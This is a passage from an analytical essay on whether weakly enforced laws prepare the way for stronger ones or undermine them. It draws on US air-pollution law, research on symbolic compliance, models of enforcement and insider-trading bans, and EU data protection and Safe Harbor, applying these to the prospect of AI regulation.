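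The politics of 1970 fit this argument. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), Graham describes President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival in 1972, competing for credit on the environment soon after the first Earth Day. The campaigner Ralph Nader had accused Muskie of being soft on polluters. The Senate passed its bill unanimously, and the House passed its own by 374 to 1.

Section 112 gave officials a strong reason not to list pollutants. The EPA had to list any pollutant that it judged to cause or contribute to an increase in deaths or serious illness. Listing started strict deadlines for setting emission limits that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and the law did not expressly let the agency consider cost or feasibility. The EPA held that any exposure to a carcinogen adds some risk, which implied that the only limit with a margin of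 safety for these substances was zero, and that could mean closing the plant. Officials could avoid that outcome by not listing the pollutant.

Graham blames the design of the law for the delays that followed, and describes the officials as reasonably well-intentioned. They kept demanding more scientific certainty before listing a pollutant. In the mid-1980s the agency was studying 37 priority pollutants, which estimates linked to between several hundred and several thousand cancer cases a year. Environmental groups pushed it into setting limits for asbestos and vinyl chloride, but over two decades it set standards for only seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). At that rate it would have needed nearly 300 years to cover a hundred.

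In 1990 Congress rewrote the section. It listed more than 100 pollutants itself instead of leaving that choice to the agency, and it based the first round of limits on what pollution-control technology could achieve.

The argument that the unenforced rule delayed a workable one rests on an alternative that Congress considered in 1970. The House bill had no separate section on hazardous pollutants, but Graham notes that it generally called for emission standards based on economic and technological feasibility. Congress adopted the Senate's stricter approach instead, then returned to technology-based limits twenty years later. Dwyer thought the damage went beyond delay, because a promise that nobody could keep polarised the debate and left no room for compromise. The House approach might have stalled too, since the agency would still have needed data, staff and the will to use them.

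The strict rule also gave environmental groups some leverage. They could sue the agency for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and industry faced the possibility of a zero limit. Sixteen years after the section passed, *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* describes environmentalists offering to accept limits based on the best available technology, instead of the strict standard, in return for a much longer list.

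Other events between the 1970 section and its 1990 replacement may explain the replacement just as well. Reitze's *Control of Hazardous Air Pollution* describes the 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and a later release in West Virginia. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that required designated industries to report to the EPA. On balance, the 1970 section seems to have delayed a general programme more than it prepared for one, because the leverage it gave environmentalists took about two decades to produce such a programme and the feasible alternative was available from the start.

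The case does not show that firms learned to ignore the law, because a company that emitted an unlisted carcinogen broke no rule under section 112. If the section did any damage, it made a better rule harder to agree on.

### Firms that appear to comply

A law can also fail to change conduct while every firm seems to obey it. In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work in very general terms. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Their lawyers and personnel managers came up with anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and training, which became standard among respectable employers. Managers then ran these procedures according to their own priorities, for example by treating a discrimination complaint as a clash of personalities. This is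 symbolic compliance, in which visible procedures suggest obedience but leave the regulated conduct unchanged, as with Europe's cookie banners.

When employees sued, employers pointed to their procedures. Judges who met this defence repeatedly began to mention the procedures, then to treat them as relevant, and sometimes to accept them as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence in some harassment cases if they had taken reasonable care, typically through a complaint procedure, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use it. Lauren Edelman called the whole process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up supplying its meaning. The tribute *Laurie Edelman Scholarship and Mentorship in Action* recalls a warning to judges against inferring compliance from "the presence of ineffective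 symbolic structures".

*Let's Talk* (2019) takes three factors that encourage this outcome from the book and relates them to financial regulation: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries. An AI law that required developers to take reasonable care, with no agreed measure of a safe model, would have the first two from the start. The third would follow once consultants and auditors sold compliance services.

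Symbolic compliance may obstruct a stronger law more than open neglect does. Three years of empty returns in Illinois suggest that something is wrong. If every employer had had a policy on file, the law would have seemed to be working, and a legislator who wanted to replace it would have had to argue against court decisions and a profession with an interest in the existing procedures.

Scholars who accept Lauren Edelman's findings disagree about how bleak they are. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' reworking of the law is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might become effective. A complaints office that achieves little still has staff, records and a budget, which could become useful under a determined manager or a stricter law. A weak law could plausibly prepare the way for a stronger one in this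 way, but only if someone inside or outside the firm wants the office to work.

### Losing respect or losing interest

People who worry about unenforced laws often confuse two dangers. One is the loss of respect that the erosion claim predicts. The other, which follows from Murray Edelman's account, is that the public believes the law is working and stops asking for more. This second danger involves no cynicism, so surveys could find trust in government rising while the problem got worse.

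Martin Luther King described something close to the first danger in *Where Do We Go from Here* (1967), which *Lovers virkning* quotes at length. Black Americans had won civil rights laws that officials and employers then evaded, and King wrote that the gap between promise and fulfilment had turned many people's hope into hostility. *Lovers virkning* connects this bitterness to the rise of the Black Power movement, though it adds that in most cases an idle law may have no consequences for the government. These people still wanted the authorities to apply the laws, so their anger created pressure for stronger action as well as reflecting a loss of faith.

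Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995 is a better example of the second danger. In polls from 1993 and 1994, 72% of Germans favoured a general traffic ban in metropolitan areas when ozone passed certain limits, and 86% favoured speed limits during smog. The car industry opposed even temporary speed limits because it feared they would set a precedent for the motorways. The act did little about ozone, yet press coverage of summer smog fell abruptly after it passed. Attention to environmental problems normally fades more gradually, which suggests that the act caused the drop, although coverage of smog also depends on the weather.

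Which danger is greater depends largely on whether people can tell if a law is working. King's supporters met discrimination every day and knew that the laws were failing. Few Germans could tell whether the smog act had changed the air. Many Norwegian maids knew too little about their law to be either disappointed or reassured by it. Organised groups also matter. Environmentalists kept track of section 112 for twenty years, which is one reason any loss of public interest did not end the matter.

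AI rules may create different dangers among different audiences at the same time. Developers and employers know whether anyone has inspected them, so they could become cynical about enforcement. Voters are more likely to be satisfied, since they mostly know only that a law passed. Legislators may still want stronger rules, as the California Assembly did when it voted to strengthen the state's bot law. But if the public thought the matter was closed, it would have had little reason to object when the bill stalled in the Senate.

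## The argument that ignored laws weaken later ones

The claim that ignored AI rules weaken later ones depends largely on how developers and employers treat the next rule after seeing one go unenforced. Legal scholars and economists have offered several explanations of how one ignored law could lead people to disobey another. Some involve a loss of respect for the law. Others hold that an ignored law can change how likely people are to get caught or how much they lose by obeying, even if their attitudes stay the same.

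### What people learn from seeing a law broken

Roy (2025), in *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, argues that passing a law with little prospect of enforcement can weaken later laws, because people judge a new law by what happened to earlier ones. Those who have often seen others break the law without consequences expect the same to happen again. Supporters of such a law often assume that it can only help, since if it doesn't change behaviour, the legislature has lost only some time.

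Expressive effects depend on such expectations. A non-smoker who points to a smoking ban is counting on the smoker and anyone listening to think that breaking the law is shameful. Where most people break some law or other, the complaint has little effect. Roy concludes that fewer people comply early with later laws, because most wait to see whether the state is serious, so the state has to begin with inspections and penalties. Roy also concludes that people who privately agree with the new rule can't use it to put pressure on others.

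Roy contrasts South Korea with India. South Koreans spent less on gifts to teachers, officials and clients soon after an anti-graft law passed in 2015. India banned dowry in the 1960s, but the ban has still had little effect, even though dowries are a heavy cost to brides' families. On this account, South Koreans expected one another to follow the law, so it gave them an acceptable excuse to stop. The contrast illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because a family that refuses to pay a dowry may lose the marriage match, whereas a parent who stops giving presents to a teacher risks much less.

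Roy argues that a law can work by expression alone only if people know the law better than they know how those around them behave, and care about the opinion of the wider public that the law is supposed to represent. Both conditions are often missing. A 2008 study in Germany found that fewer than half the population knew of a workplace harassment law passed two years earlier. British employees who had heard of their country's sexual harassment law inferred its contents from what they saw at work, so those in offices where harassment was common were unlikely to think it illegal. Roy concludes that expression works when there is no settled custom, the rule is unambiguous and people expect others to obey. The first French COVID-19 lockdown met these conditions. By the second round of restrictions, months later, people had formed their own habits, and more of them resisted.

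This evidence also limits the erosion claim, because people can learn to expect lawbreaking only if they recognise it. An employee who infers from colleagues' behaviour that harassment is legal has not lost respect for the law, and neither has a Norwegian housewife who had never heard of the Housemaid Law. The argument fits compliance officers and industry lawyers, who know the rules, better than it fits the general public. Even they may learn little about their competitors under null compliance.

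Roy's best evidence about firms comes from patent filings. In a study that Roy describes as covering 19 South American countries, foreign companies filed for patents more readily than domestic ones when governments improved their intellectual property laws. The researchers suggested that foreign companies assumed the state would enforce the new laws, while domestic companies had seen too many laws go unenforced and wanted proof of enforcement first.

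This evidence is the right kind because it concerns the response to a later law, but the gap has other possible explanations. Companies that operate abroad are probably larger, have more inventions to protect and already employ patent lawyers, so they might have filed more even if everyone had expected the same level of enforcement. A better test would compare domestic firms in countries that had enforced their earlier commercial laws with domestic firms in countries that hadn't. Roy's article is conceptual, building an argument from other researchers' findings, and has no data of its own on whether an ignored law reduced obedience to a later one.

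At the extreme, people may come to feel no general duty to obey the law and little trust in the institutions that apply it, which researchers call legal cynicism. Roy cites residents of three Philadelphia neighbourhoods who reported both attitudes, and a survey in Ghana in which people preferred vigilantes to the state for settling disputes. In such places nobody gains much by appealing to the law, and people who agree with a rule may keep quiet about it.

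Legal cynicism shows how far respect for law can fall, but it is weak evidence that unenforced regulation causes the fall. The studies mostly concern marginalised communities with a long and difficult relationship with the state, where unenforced statutes would explain little of the cynicism. Roy does suggest one link, through selective enforcement. If nearly everyone is breaking some law, officials can choose whom to prosecute, and people who see them choose arbitrarily feel less obliged to obey. A company that relies on the courts to uphold its contracts is unlikely to reject the legal system because one agency never asked for a report. It could easily conclude that the agency is not worth worrying about, which would make enforcement less credible and perhaps reduce trust in the regulator.

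Publishing violators' names may not repair the damage. In Lane and colleagues' model, a published list can still hurt violators' reputations when the fine is zero, but Roy warns that others can also learn from a long list how common the offence is. When household bills in one experiment showed the neighbourhood's average electricity use, heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. Naming most of the firms in an industry could likewise lead the few that were complying to comply less.

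### Law-breakers make poor witnesses

An ignored law could also weaken other laws without changing anyone's opinion of them. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) starts from the fact that authorities see little of what they regulate and depend on other people to report the rest. Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, and both he and Louis XIV had officers executed for it. Yet French officers fought about 10,000 duels in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, killing more than 4,000 people. Officials did not see most duels, and the witnesses usually shared the duellists' class and code of honour.

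In the model, each firm decides how far to go in some harmful practice, such as evading tax or cutting corners on product safety. Some firms are more inclined to it than others. Each firm is then randomly paired with a partner that can see what it has done. Firms prefer partners that behave as they do, because a mismatch hurts them. A careful manufacturer, for example, doesn't want its parts combined with shoddy ones. The average level of the practice across the economy also harms every firm a little.

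The law sets a ceiling on the practice. Officials detect a breach on their own with probability η (eta). If they miss it, the partner can report it, but only if the partner is obeying the law, since an investigation would expose the partner's own breaches too. A firm that gets caught pays a fine and has to come down to the ceiling. If h is the share of firms that obey, and law-abiding firms always report, a law-breaker's chance of getting caught is

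η + (1 − η) × h.

Suppose officials catch 10% of breaches on their own. If 90% of firms obey, a law-breaker gets caught 91% of the time. If only 20% obey, the figure is 28%. With a fine of $100,000, the expected penalty is $91,000 in the first case and $28,000 in the second. A firm that could make $50,000 by breaking the law will obey when most others do and break it when most others don't. The law, the fine and the number of inspectors are the same in both cases, so a society can settle into either pattern and stay there. A large enough fine removes the pattern in which most firms break the law. A stricter legal limit usually leads more firms to break the law, although those that still obey behave better than before.

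Acemoglu and Jackson then add a second law on a different subject, and a firm can report a breach of either law only if it obeys both. In their example, a firm reports its partner for an environmental offence and then finds officials examining its own tax records. Suppose 80% of firms obey the tax law and there is no environmental law. A tax cheat gets caught 82% of the time. The legislature then passes an environmental law so strict that only 20% of firms obey both laws. A tax cheat now gets caught 28% of the time, although the tax law, its fine and its inspectors have not changed. More firms then cheat on their taxes, so even fewer can safely report anyone.

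This is a spillover in the full sense, and it happens in the model without anyone becoming cynical. Not every poorly enforced law causes one, though. In the same model, a second law about as strict as the first makes firms more willing to obey the first, because a clean record lets them report misconduct on both subjects. The damage comes from a law that most firms are unwilling to follow. A modest first law that firms can easily meet could improve compliance elsewhere, as supporters of the stepping-stone claim would hope.

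The spillover also depends on the second law being risky to break. A firm with something to hide stays silent because an inspection could cost it money. If nobody can detect, prove or punish a breach of the second law, the firm can report its partner as before. Illinois employers who ignored the video interview reporting duty, for which the law sets no penalty, have no reason to keep quiet about anything else because of that breach. On this reasoning, an unenforced rule with heavy fines, which officials could start to apply at any time, threatens other laws more than an unenforceable rule does. An amnesty for whistle-blowers, which Acemoglu and Jackson also discuss, would reduce the threat.

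The model's other assumptions are also open to dispute. It pairs firms at random, but Acemoglu and Jackson note that private reporting is less powerful when law-breakers can choose one another as partners, as smugglers do. They use duelling and tax evasion to motivate the theory, but these examples do not test whether one law disabled another.

### Sudden bans and gradual ones

Acemoglu and Jackson also compare two ways of reaching the same strict law. In this version of the model, each new generation of firms has to work with the previous generation, whose practices are already fixed. Older firms may keep those practices if they obeyed the law in force when they started.

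A simplified example leaves out differences between firms and keeps only the cost of a mismatch. Suppose every firm's practice is at 50 on a scale where higher numbers mean more harm. A mismatch costs a firm the square of the gap between its practice and its partner's. The fine is 2,000 in the same units, and officials catch 5% of breaches unaided.

Suppose the legislature lowers the ceiling from 50 to 20 in one step. A new firm that obeys is 30 points away from its older partner, which costs it 900. A new firm that stays at 50 matches its partner, and the partner won't report it, because a report would force the new firm down to 20 and create the mismatch. The only risk is that officials find out, in which case the new firm bears both the fine and the mismatch. The expected cost is 5% of 2,900, or 145, so the new firm breaks the law, as does every other firm in its generation. The next generation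 then has to work with law-breakers, who cannot report anyone.

Suppose the legislature instead lowers the ceiling to 45. Obeying costs 25, the square of 5, and the expected cost of disobeying is 5% of 2,025, or about 101, so new firms obey. The next generation has partners at 45 and a ceiling of 40, so the calculation is the same. After six steps the ceiling is at 20 and no firm has broken the law. The sudden ban had the same final ceiling, fine and chance of detection, but every firm in its first generation ignored it.

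Acemoglu and Jackson's proof that gradual tightening works better than abrupt tightening applies to a society in which officials detect few breaches, firms care mostly about matching their partners, and firms look back to the previous generation instead of ahead to the next. It also requires officials to catch some breaches. In the example, a new firm accepts the small step only because the expected cost of disobeying, 101, is more than the cost of obeying, 25, and all of that 101 comes from the chance that officials will find out. If they caught 1% of breaches instead of 5%, the expected cost of disobeying would be about 20, and firms would ignore even the small step. Smaller steps would make weak enforcement more effective, but with no chance of detection, firms would ignore a step of any size.

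Laws that clash with custom do not always fail. Acemoglu and Jackson themselves cite federal civil rights legislation in the American South, where the national government enforced rules that contradicted local practice and changed it. King's complaint about evasion shows that this took time. But the case suggests that an abrupt law can succeed with enough resources behind it. This is consistent with the model, in which a large increase in fines or detection moves everyone to compliance.

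Public protest is another reason for caution about strict laws. *Unjust Laws and Illegal Norms* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2008) models people who feel freer to break a law when they see many others object to it. In the model, if a law is much harsher than most people think fair, a higher penalty can provoke so much protest that violations rise. The paper cites the American record industry, which in 2003 began suing people who shared music online. Use of the main file-sharing services fell in September, but by October it was well above its earlier level. Two months of downloads is weak evidence, since students returning to university could also have raised the numbers.

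In the same model, delaying the start of a law can make it less effective. Opponents can organise as soon as the legislature passes the law, but the penalty doesn't deter anyone until it takes effect. If the delay is long enough, protest and violations may both settle at a high level before the law begins, and the penalty may then be too small to bring them down. Carbonara and colleagues suggest shorter delays or a series of smaller changes.

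But they also recommend something close to the stepping-stone claim. For an unpopular rule, a legislature might first pass a law that states the principle without a penalty, then add an enforceable one. Some people would come to accept the principle in the meantime, so there would be less protest when the penalty arrived. Roy objects that the framework leaves out what people expect from their past experience of compliance. The disagreement depends on that omission, because in the model the first law can only persuade people, while in Roy's account people also notice that others are ignoring it.

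The two views may apply to different kinds of law. A statute that states a principle and sets no penalty contains no threat that could prove empty, unlike one with large fines that are never collected. A law with no penalty is therefore the safer first step if firms learn to ignore laws mainly by seeing threatened penalties go unenforced, but not if they learn it by seeing other firms ignore the law. Neither work has evidence that would decide between these possibilities.

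### When the law-abiding lose out

A third way an ignored law could do harm is by penalising the people who obey it. *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two firms can each use a harmful practice that gives it an advantage. The table shows their profits, with firm A's first.

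| | Firm B obeys | Firm B breaks the law |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A obeys | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A breaks the law | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a law, each firm makes more by using the practice whatever the other does. It makes 5 instead of 3 if the other firm refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other firm uses it. So both use it, and each makes 1. If the government bans the practice and enforces the ban, each makes 3, so the ban is a good law. Now suppose the government doesn't enforce it. Firm A obeys anyway, perhaps because its managers think they should or because they fear for its reputation, but Firm B doesn't. A makes nothing and B makes 5, so A is worse off than with no law, when it would have made 1.

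The example needs some firms to obey without enforcement, which is the response that proponents of expressive theories hope for. A law that nobody obeyed would leave each firm with a payoff of 1 and do no harm. The matrix does not show that society loses, because the two firms together make 5 under the unenforced ban and 2 with no law. Bhattacharya and Daouk acknowledge that judging the effect on society would require weighting each side and counting the cost of enforcement. They add that the argument holds only if the banned thing protects its user as well as harming others, as a gun does. People who give up their guns under an unenforced ban are vulnerable to those who keep them.

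Pollution laws don't fit, they argue, because pollution harms other people without protecting the polluter from them. A factory that stops polluting does not become more exposed to its neighbours' smoke. This limit isn't clear-cut, since the factory still pays for filters that its rivals don't buy and could lose business to them. The protection condition matters mainly in the other half of the argument, where violators behave worse than they would have with no law.

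Insider trading, where company insiders buy or sell shares using information the public lacks, shows how that can happen. In the paper's model, each new share is equally likely to gain or lose $1. Suppose there is one insider for every four ordinary traders, and the insiders' information is right 60% of the time. With no law, all the insiders trade. They compete with one another, so none earns enough to pay for better information. Investors who know that some of the people they trade with are insiders protect themselves by paying 4 cents less per share, so the company raises less money.

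An enforced ban removes the discount. If instead the ban goes unenforced and half the insiders stop trading, the other half face less competition, earn more and now find it worth paying for perfect information. There are fewer insiders, but each is much better informed, and the discount rises to about 11 cents. If only a tenth of the insiders kept trading, the discount would be about 2.4 cents, lower than with no law. In this example, the unenforced ban does more harm than good once more than one insider in six ignores it. The result also requires that perfect information is neither so cheap that everyone would already have bought it nor too expensive for anyone to buy.

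Bhattacharya and Daouk tested the prediction on stock markets. At the end of 1998, about 80% of emerging markets had a law against insider trading, but about 70% of those had never enforced it. They used monthly returns from 55 countries between 1969 and 1998 to estimate the cost of equity, the return investors demand for holding shares, after allowing for risk. They counted a law as enforced from the first prosecution under it.

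In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country banned insider trading but didn't enforce the ban. In developed markets, an unenforced ban made no measurable difference. Once a country began to prosecute, the cost of equity fell in both groups. This pattern fits the paper's theory, on its assumption that emerging markets have more insiders who trade without fear of punishment.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. The main estimate is a rise of about 2.7 percentage points a month, and simpler methods gave about 1 and 2.1 points, but a typical market in the sample returned only around 1% a month in total. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Countries choose when to pass such laws, and they may do so when their markets are already in trouble. Bhattacharya and Daouk modelled the decision to pass and enforce a law alongside its effects, using measures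 of corruption, public order and the quality of the bureaucracy, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Other checks gave mixed results. When a corruption index replaced the division into emerging and developed markets, unenforced bans raised the cost of equity in more corrupt countries and lowered it in less corrupt ones. A measure of controls on foreign investment gave a similar pattern, but the share of foreign investors, the protection of minority shareholders and a survey measure of trust gave no significant results. Data for the last two came from a single year, which may explain their lack of significance. In developed countries too, an unenforced ban coincided with thinner trading, so the cost of equity may not capture all the harm.

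The paper recommends waiting until enforcement is certain only for laws that fit its theory, in countries with less respect for the rule of law. An unenforced ban that lowers the cost of equity in less corrupt countries gives some support to the stepping-stone side, because it suggests that enough people obeyed the ban to make it worthwhile.

Their data cover a law's effect on the conduct it bans. They do not show whether investors or insiders took the next financial law less seriously. The claim that firms that lost money by obeying one unenforced ban would hesitate to obey the next is still an inference from the payoff matrix.

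In seven of the 55 countries on Bhattacharya and Daouk's list, including Sweden, South Korea and Malaysia, the first prosecution for insider trading came ten or more years after the law. In the United States it took 27 years, from 1934 to 1961, though not simply through neglect. The 1934 statute bans fraud in general and does not mention insider trading, so officials had to work out what it covered. Still, if enforcement lowers the cost of equity even after a long delay, years of inactivity need not ruin a law for good. Bhattacharya and Daouk report from their earlier research that a first prosecution is almost equivalent to a change of regulatory regime.

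### Unjust laws and ordinary dishonesty

The belief that one bad law makes people respect other laws less is much older than the research on it. Towards the end of Prohibition, prominent Americans worried that widespread drinking had taught people to ignore other laws. In 1975 Lawrence Friedman asked how far disillusionment with a law spreads and how it affects behaviour. Thirty years later, in *Flouting the Law*, Nadler reported that a thorough search had found no experiments on the question, and described three new ones.

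In the first experiment, 98 students read six news stories, three of them about laws on the seizure of property, income tax and landlords' searches of tenants' homes. Half read versions that stressed the benefits of these laws, and half read versions that stressed their injustice. A different researcher, who seemed to be running a separate study, then asked how likely they were to commit eight minor offences. Students who had read the versions stressing injustice said they were more likely to offend, by 0.41 of a standard deviation on the combined measure, a small to moderate difference. The difference was clearest for copying software illegally. The differences for speeding, drink driving and under-age drinking were too small to be reliable, and there was no difference for tax evasion.

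These were statements about future behaviour. The study also had no group that read neither version, so it cannot separate the effect of reading about unjust laws from the effect of reading about just ones. A pilot study suggests that reading about unjust laws mattered more, because other students had rated the "just" versions at 5.05 on a nine-point scale, almost exactly neutral, and the "unjust" versions at 2.95.

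The other two experiments measured a decision. Participants learned about David Cash, an 18-year-old who walked away while his friend attacked a seven-year-old girl in a Nevada casino. The friend raped and murdered her. Some participants then read a fictional report that Cash had gone to prison for a year, and others read that he had received no punishment. All participants then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping trolley and would go to prison for life under a "three strikes" law if convicted. The judge's instructions told them to apply the law regardless of sympathy. Nadler treated a not-guilty verdict as a refusal to obey.

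Among 228 students, the story about Cash made no overall difference. They voted not guilty 43% of the time when he went unpunished and 41% when he was in prison. Women were more lenient after the unjust ending and men after the just one, which Nadler had not predicted. Among 149 adults recruited online, the difference was reliable, with 39% voting not guilty after the unjust ending and 16% after the just one. A further group who read nothing about Cash voted not guilty 24% of the time, which did not differ reliably from either rate. Again, the injustice may have reduced obedience, or a just outcome may have increased it.

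The experiments are more relevant to non-enforcement than they first appear, because the injustice in the Cash story is a failure to punish someone who seems to deserve it. But people were angry about Cash because a child had died and he had done nothing to help. A regulator's failure to ask for an overdue report is unlikely to cause similar anger, just as guests in the German bistro's smoke-free room did not mind the violations next door. Non-enforcement is more likely to seem unjust when there is an identifiable victim, or when officials punish one firm and ignore another that did the same thing.

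The disobedience in the jury experiments also differs from the kind that matters for regulation. A juror who acquits a man to spare him life in prison breaks the rules out of mercy and gains nothing, whereas a company that skips a safety test saves money. Nadler points out this limit and leaves open how long the effect lasts and whether any bad mood would have had the same result. On balance, the experiments support the idea that a sense of injustice can spread from one law to another over a short period.

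### What remains untested

A laboratory experiment could provide part of the comparison needed to test the erosion claim. Participants might play a game for money under one of four arrangements: no rule, a rule with no penalty, a rule with a fine that the experimenter never collects, or a rule with a fine that the experimenter does collect. They would all then play a different game under the same new rule, with the same modest chance of detection. If participants who had seen uncollected fines obeyed the new rule less than those who had started with no rule, that would support the erosion claim. The group whose rule had no penalty would help settle the disagreement between Roy and Carbonara and colleagues.

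Such an experiment would not show whether firms react like students. Stock market regulation could help answer that question, because many of the countries in Bhattacharya and Daouk's data later passed other financial laws. Researchers could check whether companies obeyed those laws less in countries that had not enforced their insider-trading bans. They would have to separate the effect of the unenforced ban from the effect of a weak regulator, which would hold back enforcement of both the ban and the later laws. The most informative case would be a country that left its ban unenforced and then set up a well-funded agency, since low compliance under the new agency would suggest that the earlier neglect had a lasting effect.

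It is also unclear how quickly each kind of loss could be reversed. Enforcement credibility may return as soon as the authorities bring one serious case. A felt duty to obey might not, and a firm that paid to comply while its rivals didn't may remember the expense for years. Legislators could reasonably accept a brief loss of credibility in order to pass a rule early, but a lasting loss of felt duty would probably not be worth it.

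How far disrespect for one law spreads to others is just as uncertain. An employer that ignores one reporting duty might discount only that duty, everything the same agency does, or all regulation of its industry. Spillover seems most likely when the same officials apply both laws to the same firms on the same subject, because the firms' experience with the first law is then good evidence about the second.

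## Data-protection law before and after the GDPR

European data-protection law offers a closer look at how firms treat a later law. For two decades the European Union (EU) had a weakly enforced law on personal data. It then passed a much stronger one, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covering the same subject and many of the same firms. The stepping-stone claim should therefore hold here if it holds anywhere.

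The German state of Hesse passed the first data-protection statute in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. By 1995 only two of the EU's fifteen members, Italy and Greece, had no such law.

### A directive with weak sanctions

In 1995 the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive to protect people's privacy and to let personal data move freely between member states. As a directive, it left each state to write its own law to meet those aims.

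The directive applied to information about any identifiable person. An organisation needed a lawful ground, such as consent, to use the information. It had to tell people how it used their data and let them see the data on request. It could normally send data outside the EU only to countries with adequate protection. Each member state had to set up an independent authority with powers to investigate, intervene and go to court.

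The directive left penalties to the member states, and the results varied widely. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Data Protection in the European Union* (2010), the authorities in Belgium and the United Kingdom could only negotiate a settlement with an offender, and Estonian courts had never imposed a criminal penalty. Authorities in other countries could issue fines, but these were often too small or too rare to deter many people. Exceptions included the €1.4 million in fines that the supermarket chain Lidl accepted in Germany in 2008. Most of the directive was unenforced rather than unenforceable, since an inspector with enough staff and legal power could have found many breaches by checking a company's records.

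### What the reviews found

Governments were slow to apply the directive they had agreed to. Most reported their national laws to the European Commission, the EU's executive, only in 2000 and 2001, more than a year after the October 1998 deadline. As a result, the Commission's *First Report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC)* (2003) came out 18 months late. The Commission suspected three linked problems. Data-protection authorities had too little money and gave enforcement a low priority. Companies complied patchily because the rules looked burdensome and the risk of getting caught seemed low. Most people knew little about their rights, which may have been why companies saw so little risk. The Commission admitted that much of its evidence was anecdotal.

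The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found much the same seven years later. Several authorities lacked staff, money, independence or full powers, and they generally preferred registration and publicity to punishment. The news report *Data violations unpunished in EU* (2010) lists seven countries, including Germany, France and Britain, where the agency had found few or no prosecutions and sanctions. The agency found no case in Cyprus, Malta, Portugal or Latvia in which a victim had won compensation.

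Enforcement clearly had little credibility, but companies did not seem to think less of the law itself. In the Commission's online questionnaire, 69% of the 982 organisations that replied called data-protection rules necessary, and fewer than 3% wanted to abolish them. The Commission also noticed that businesses had moved from opposing regulation outright to discussing how it should work. Anyone could answer the questionnaire, so its results may not be representative. In a proper survey published in 2008, 91% of those responsible for data protection in the companies interviewed considered the requirements necessary, though 35% found some too strict.

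The respondents had a professional interest in the rules, and it is easy to approve of a rule that nobody enforces. But the erosion claim implies that years without enforcement should lead to contempt for the law, and neither survey shows any. Companies seem to have kept believing that the law deserved respect, even though they did not expect anyone to check whether they obeyed it.

In a 2008 survey of 27,000 people across the EU, a majority worried about how organisations handled their data, and the level of concern was the same as in 1991. According to Murray Edelman's account of symbolic laws, concern should have fallen after the directive passed. Only 28% knew that their country had a data-protection authority, so most people can have neither trusted nor distrusted it. In the few countries with repeated surveys, awareness of the authority rose slowly, for example from 23% to 29.5% in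 Latvia between 2003 and 2005.

The weak law also gave officials a reason to wait. In 2003 the Commission decided not to amend the directive, arguing that most national laws were too new to judge and that better application could solve many of the problems. It also feared that reopening the text would weaken it, because many proposed changes would have reduced protection for individuals as well as the burden on companies. Most member states agreed, and the Commission did not propose a replacement until 2012. Sweden had likewise put off a law on maids' working hours, partly to see how Norway's turned out.

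### Safe Harbor

The gap between promise and practice was clearest in transfers of data to the United States, which had no general privacy law that met the EU's standard. In 2000 the Commission accepted a compromise called Safe Harbor, which let an American company receive European data if it declared every year to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the principles were binding on companies that joined. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, could punish a company for deception if it broke them.

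*The US Safe Harbor* (2008), a study by the Australian consultancy Galexia, checked all 1,597 entries on the official list. Only 1,109 were current members, and only 348 of those met the most basic requirements of the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution. Many had no public privacy policy, or had one that did not mention Safe Harbor. Another 206 organisations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. Galexia did not test the other six principles.

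Galexia counted 209 members that had chosen an expensive arbitration service to handle complaints. One such service charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a case cost at least $1,430. The companies either did not mention these costs or expected the customer to share them. This is a clear case of symbolic compliance, since the companies had a complaints procedure that few customers could afford to use.

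In 2013, Galexia repeated its count of false claims, and the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) gives the results.

| | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Current members | 1,109 | 3,246 |
| Organisations falsely claiming membership | 206 | 427 |
| False claims as a share of members and false claimants together | 16% | 12% |

The number of false claims doubled, but the share fell slightly because membership nearly tripled. If companies had been learning from one another that they could lie safely, the share should have risen. Enforcement, which began between the two counts, may have prevented that rise. The FTC received no complaints in the scheme's first ten years, so it started looking for violations itself and brought ten cases between 2009 and 2012. Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to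 Be Safe Harbor Certified* notes that Galexia's study came out before the first of these cases, though nobody outside the agency knows what prompted the cases.

Most of the ten cases concerned companies that had let their membership lapse but still advertised it. This was the easiest breach to prove, because anyone could compare a company's website with the official list. It was much harder for outsiders to see whether members handled data properly. The FTC later settled with twelve more companies over lapsed memberships. The law firm Osborne Clarke thought the settlements were little more than a telling-off, because the companies only agreed to stop doing something that was already illegal.

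European authorities did even less. They could suspend transfers to a member in some circumstances, but by 2013 the Commission knew of no case in which they had done so. Businesses complained that the lack of enforcement distorted competition, which is the harm to law-abiding firms that Bhattacharya and Daouk describe. False claims also seem to have hurt honest members' reputations. *The Plain Truth About Safe Harbor*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies false claims as the main threat to the whole scheme's credibility.

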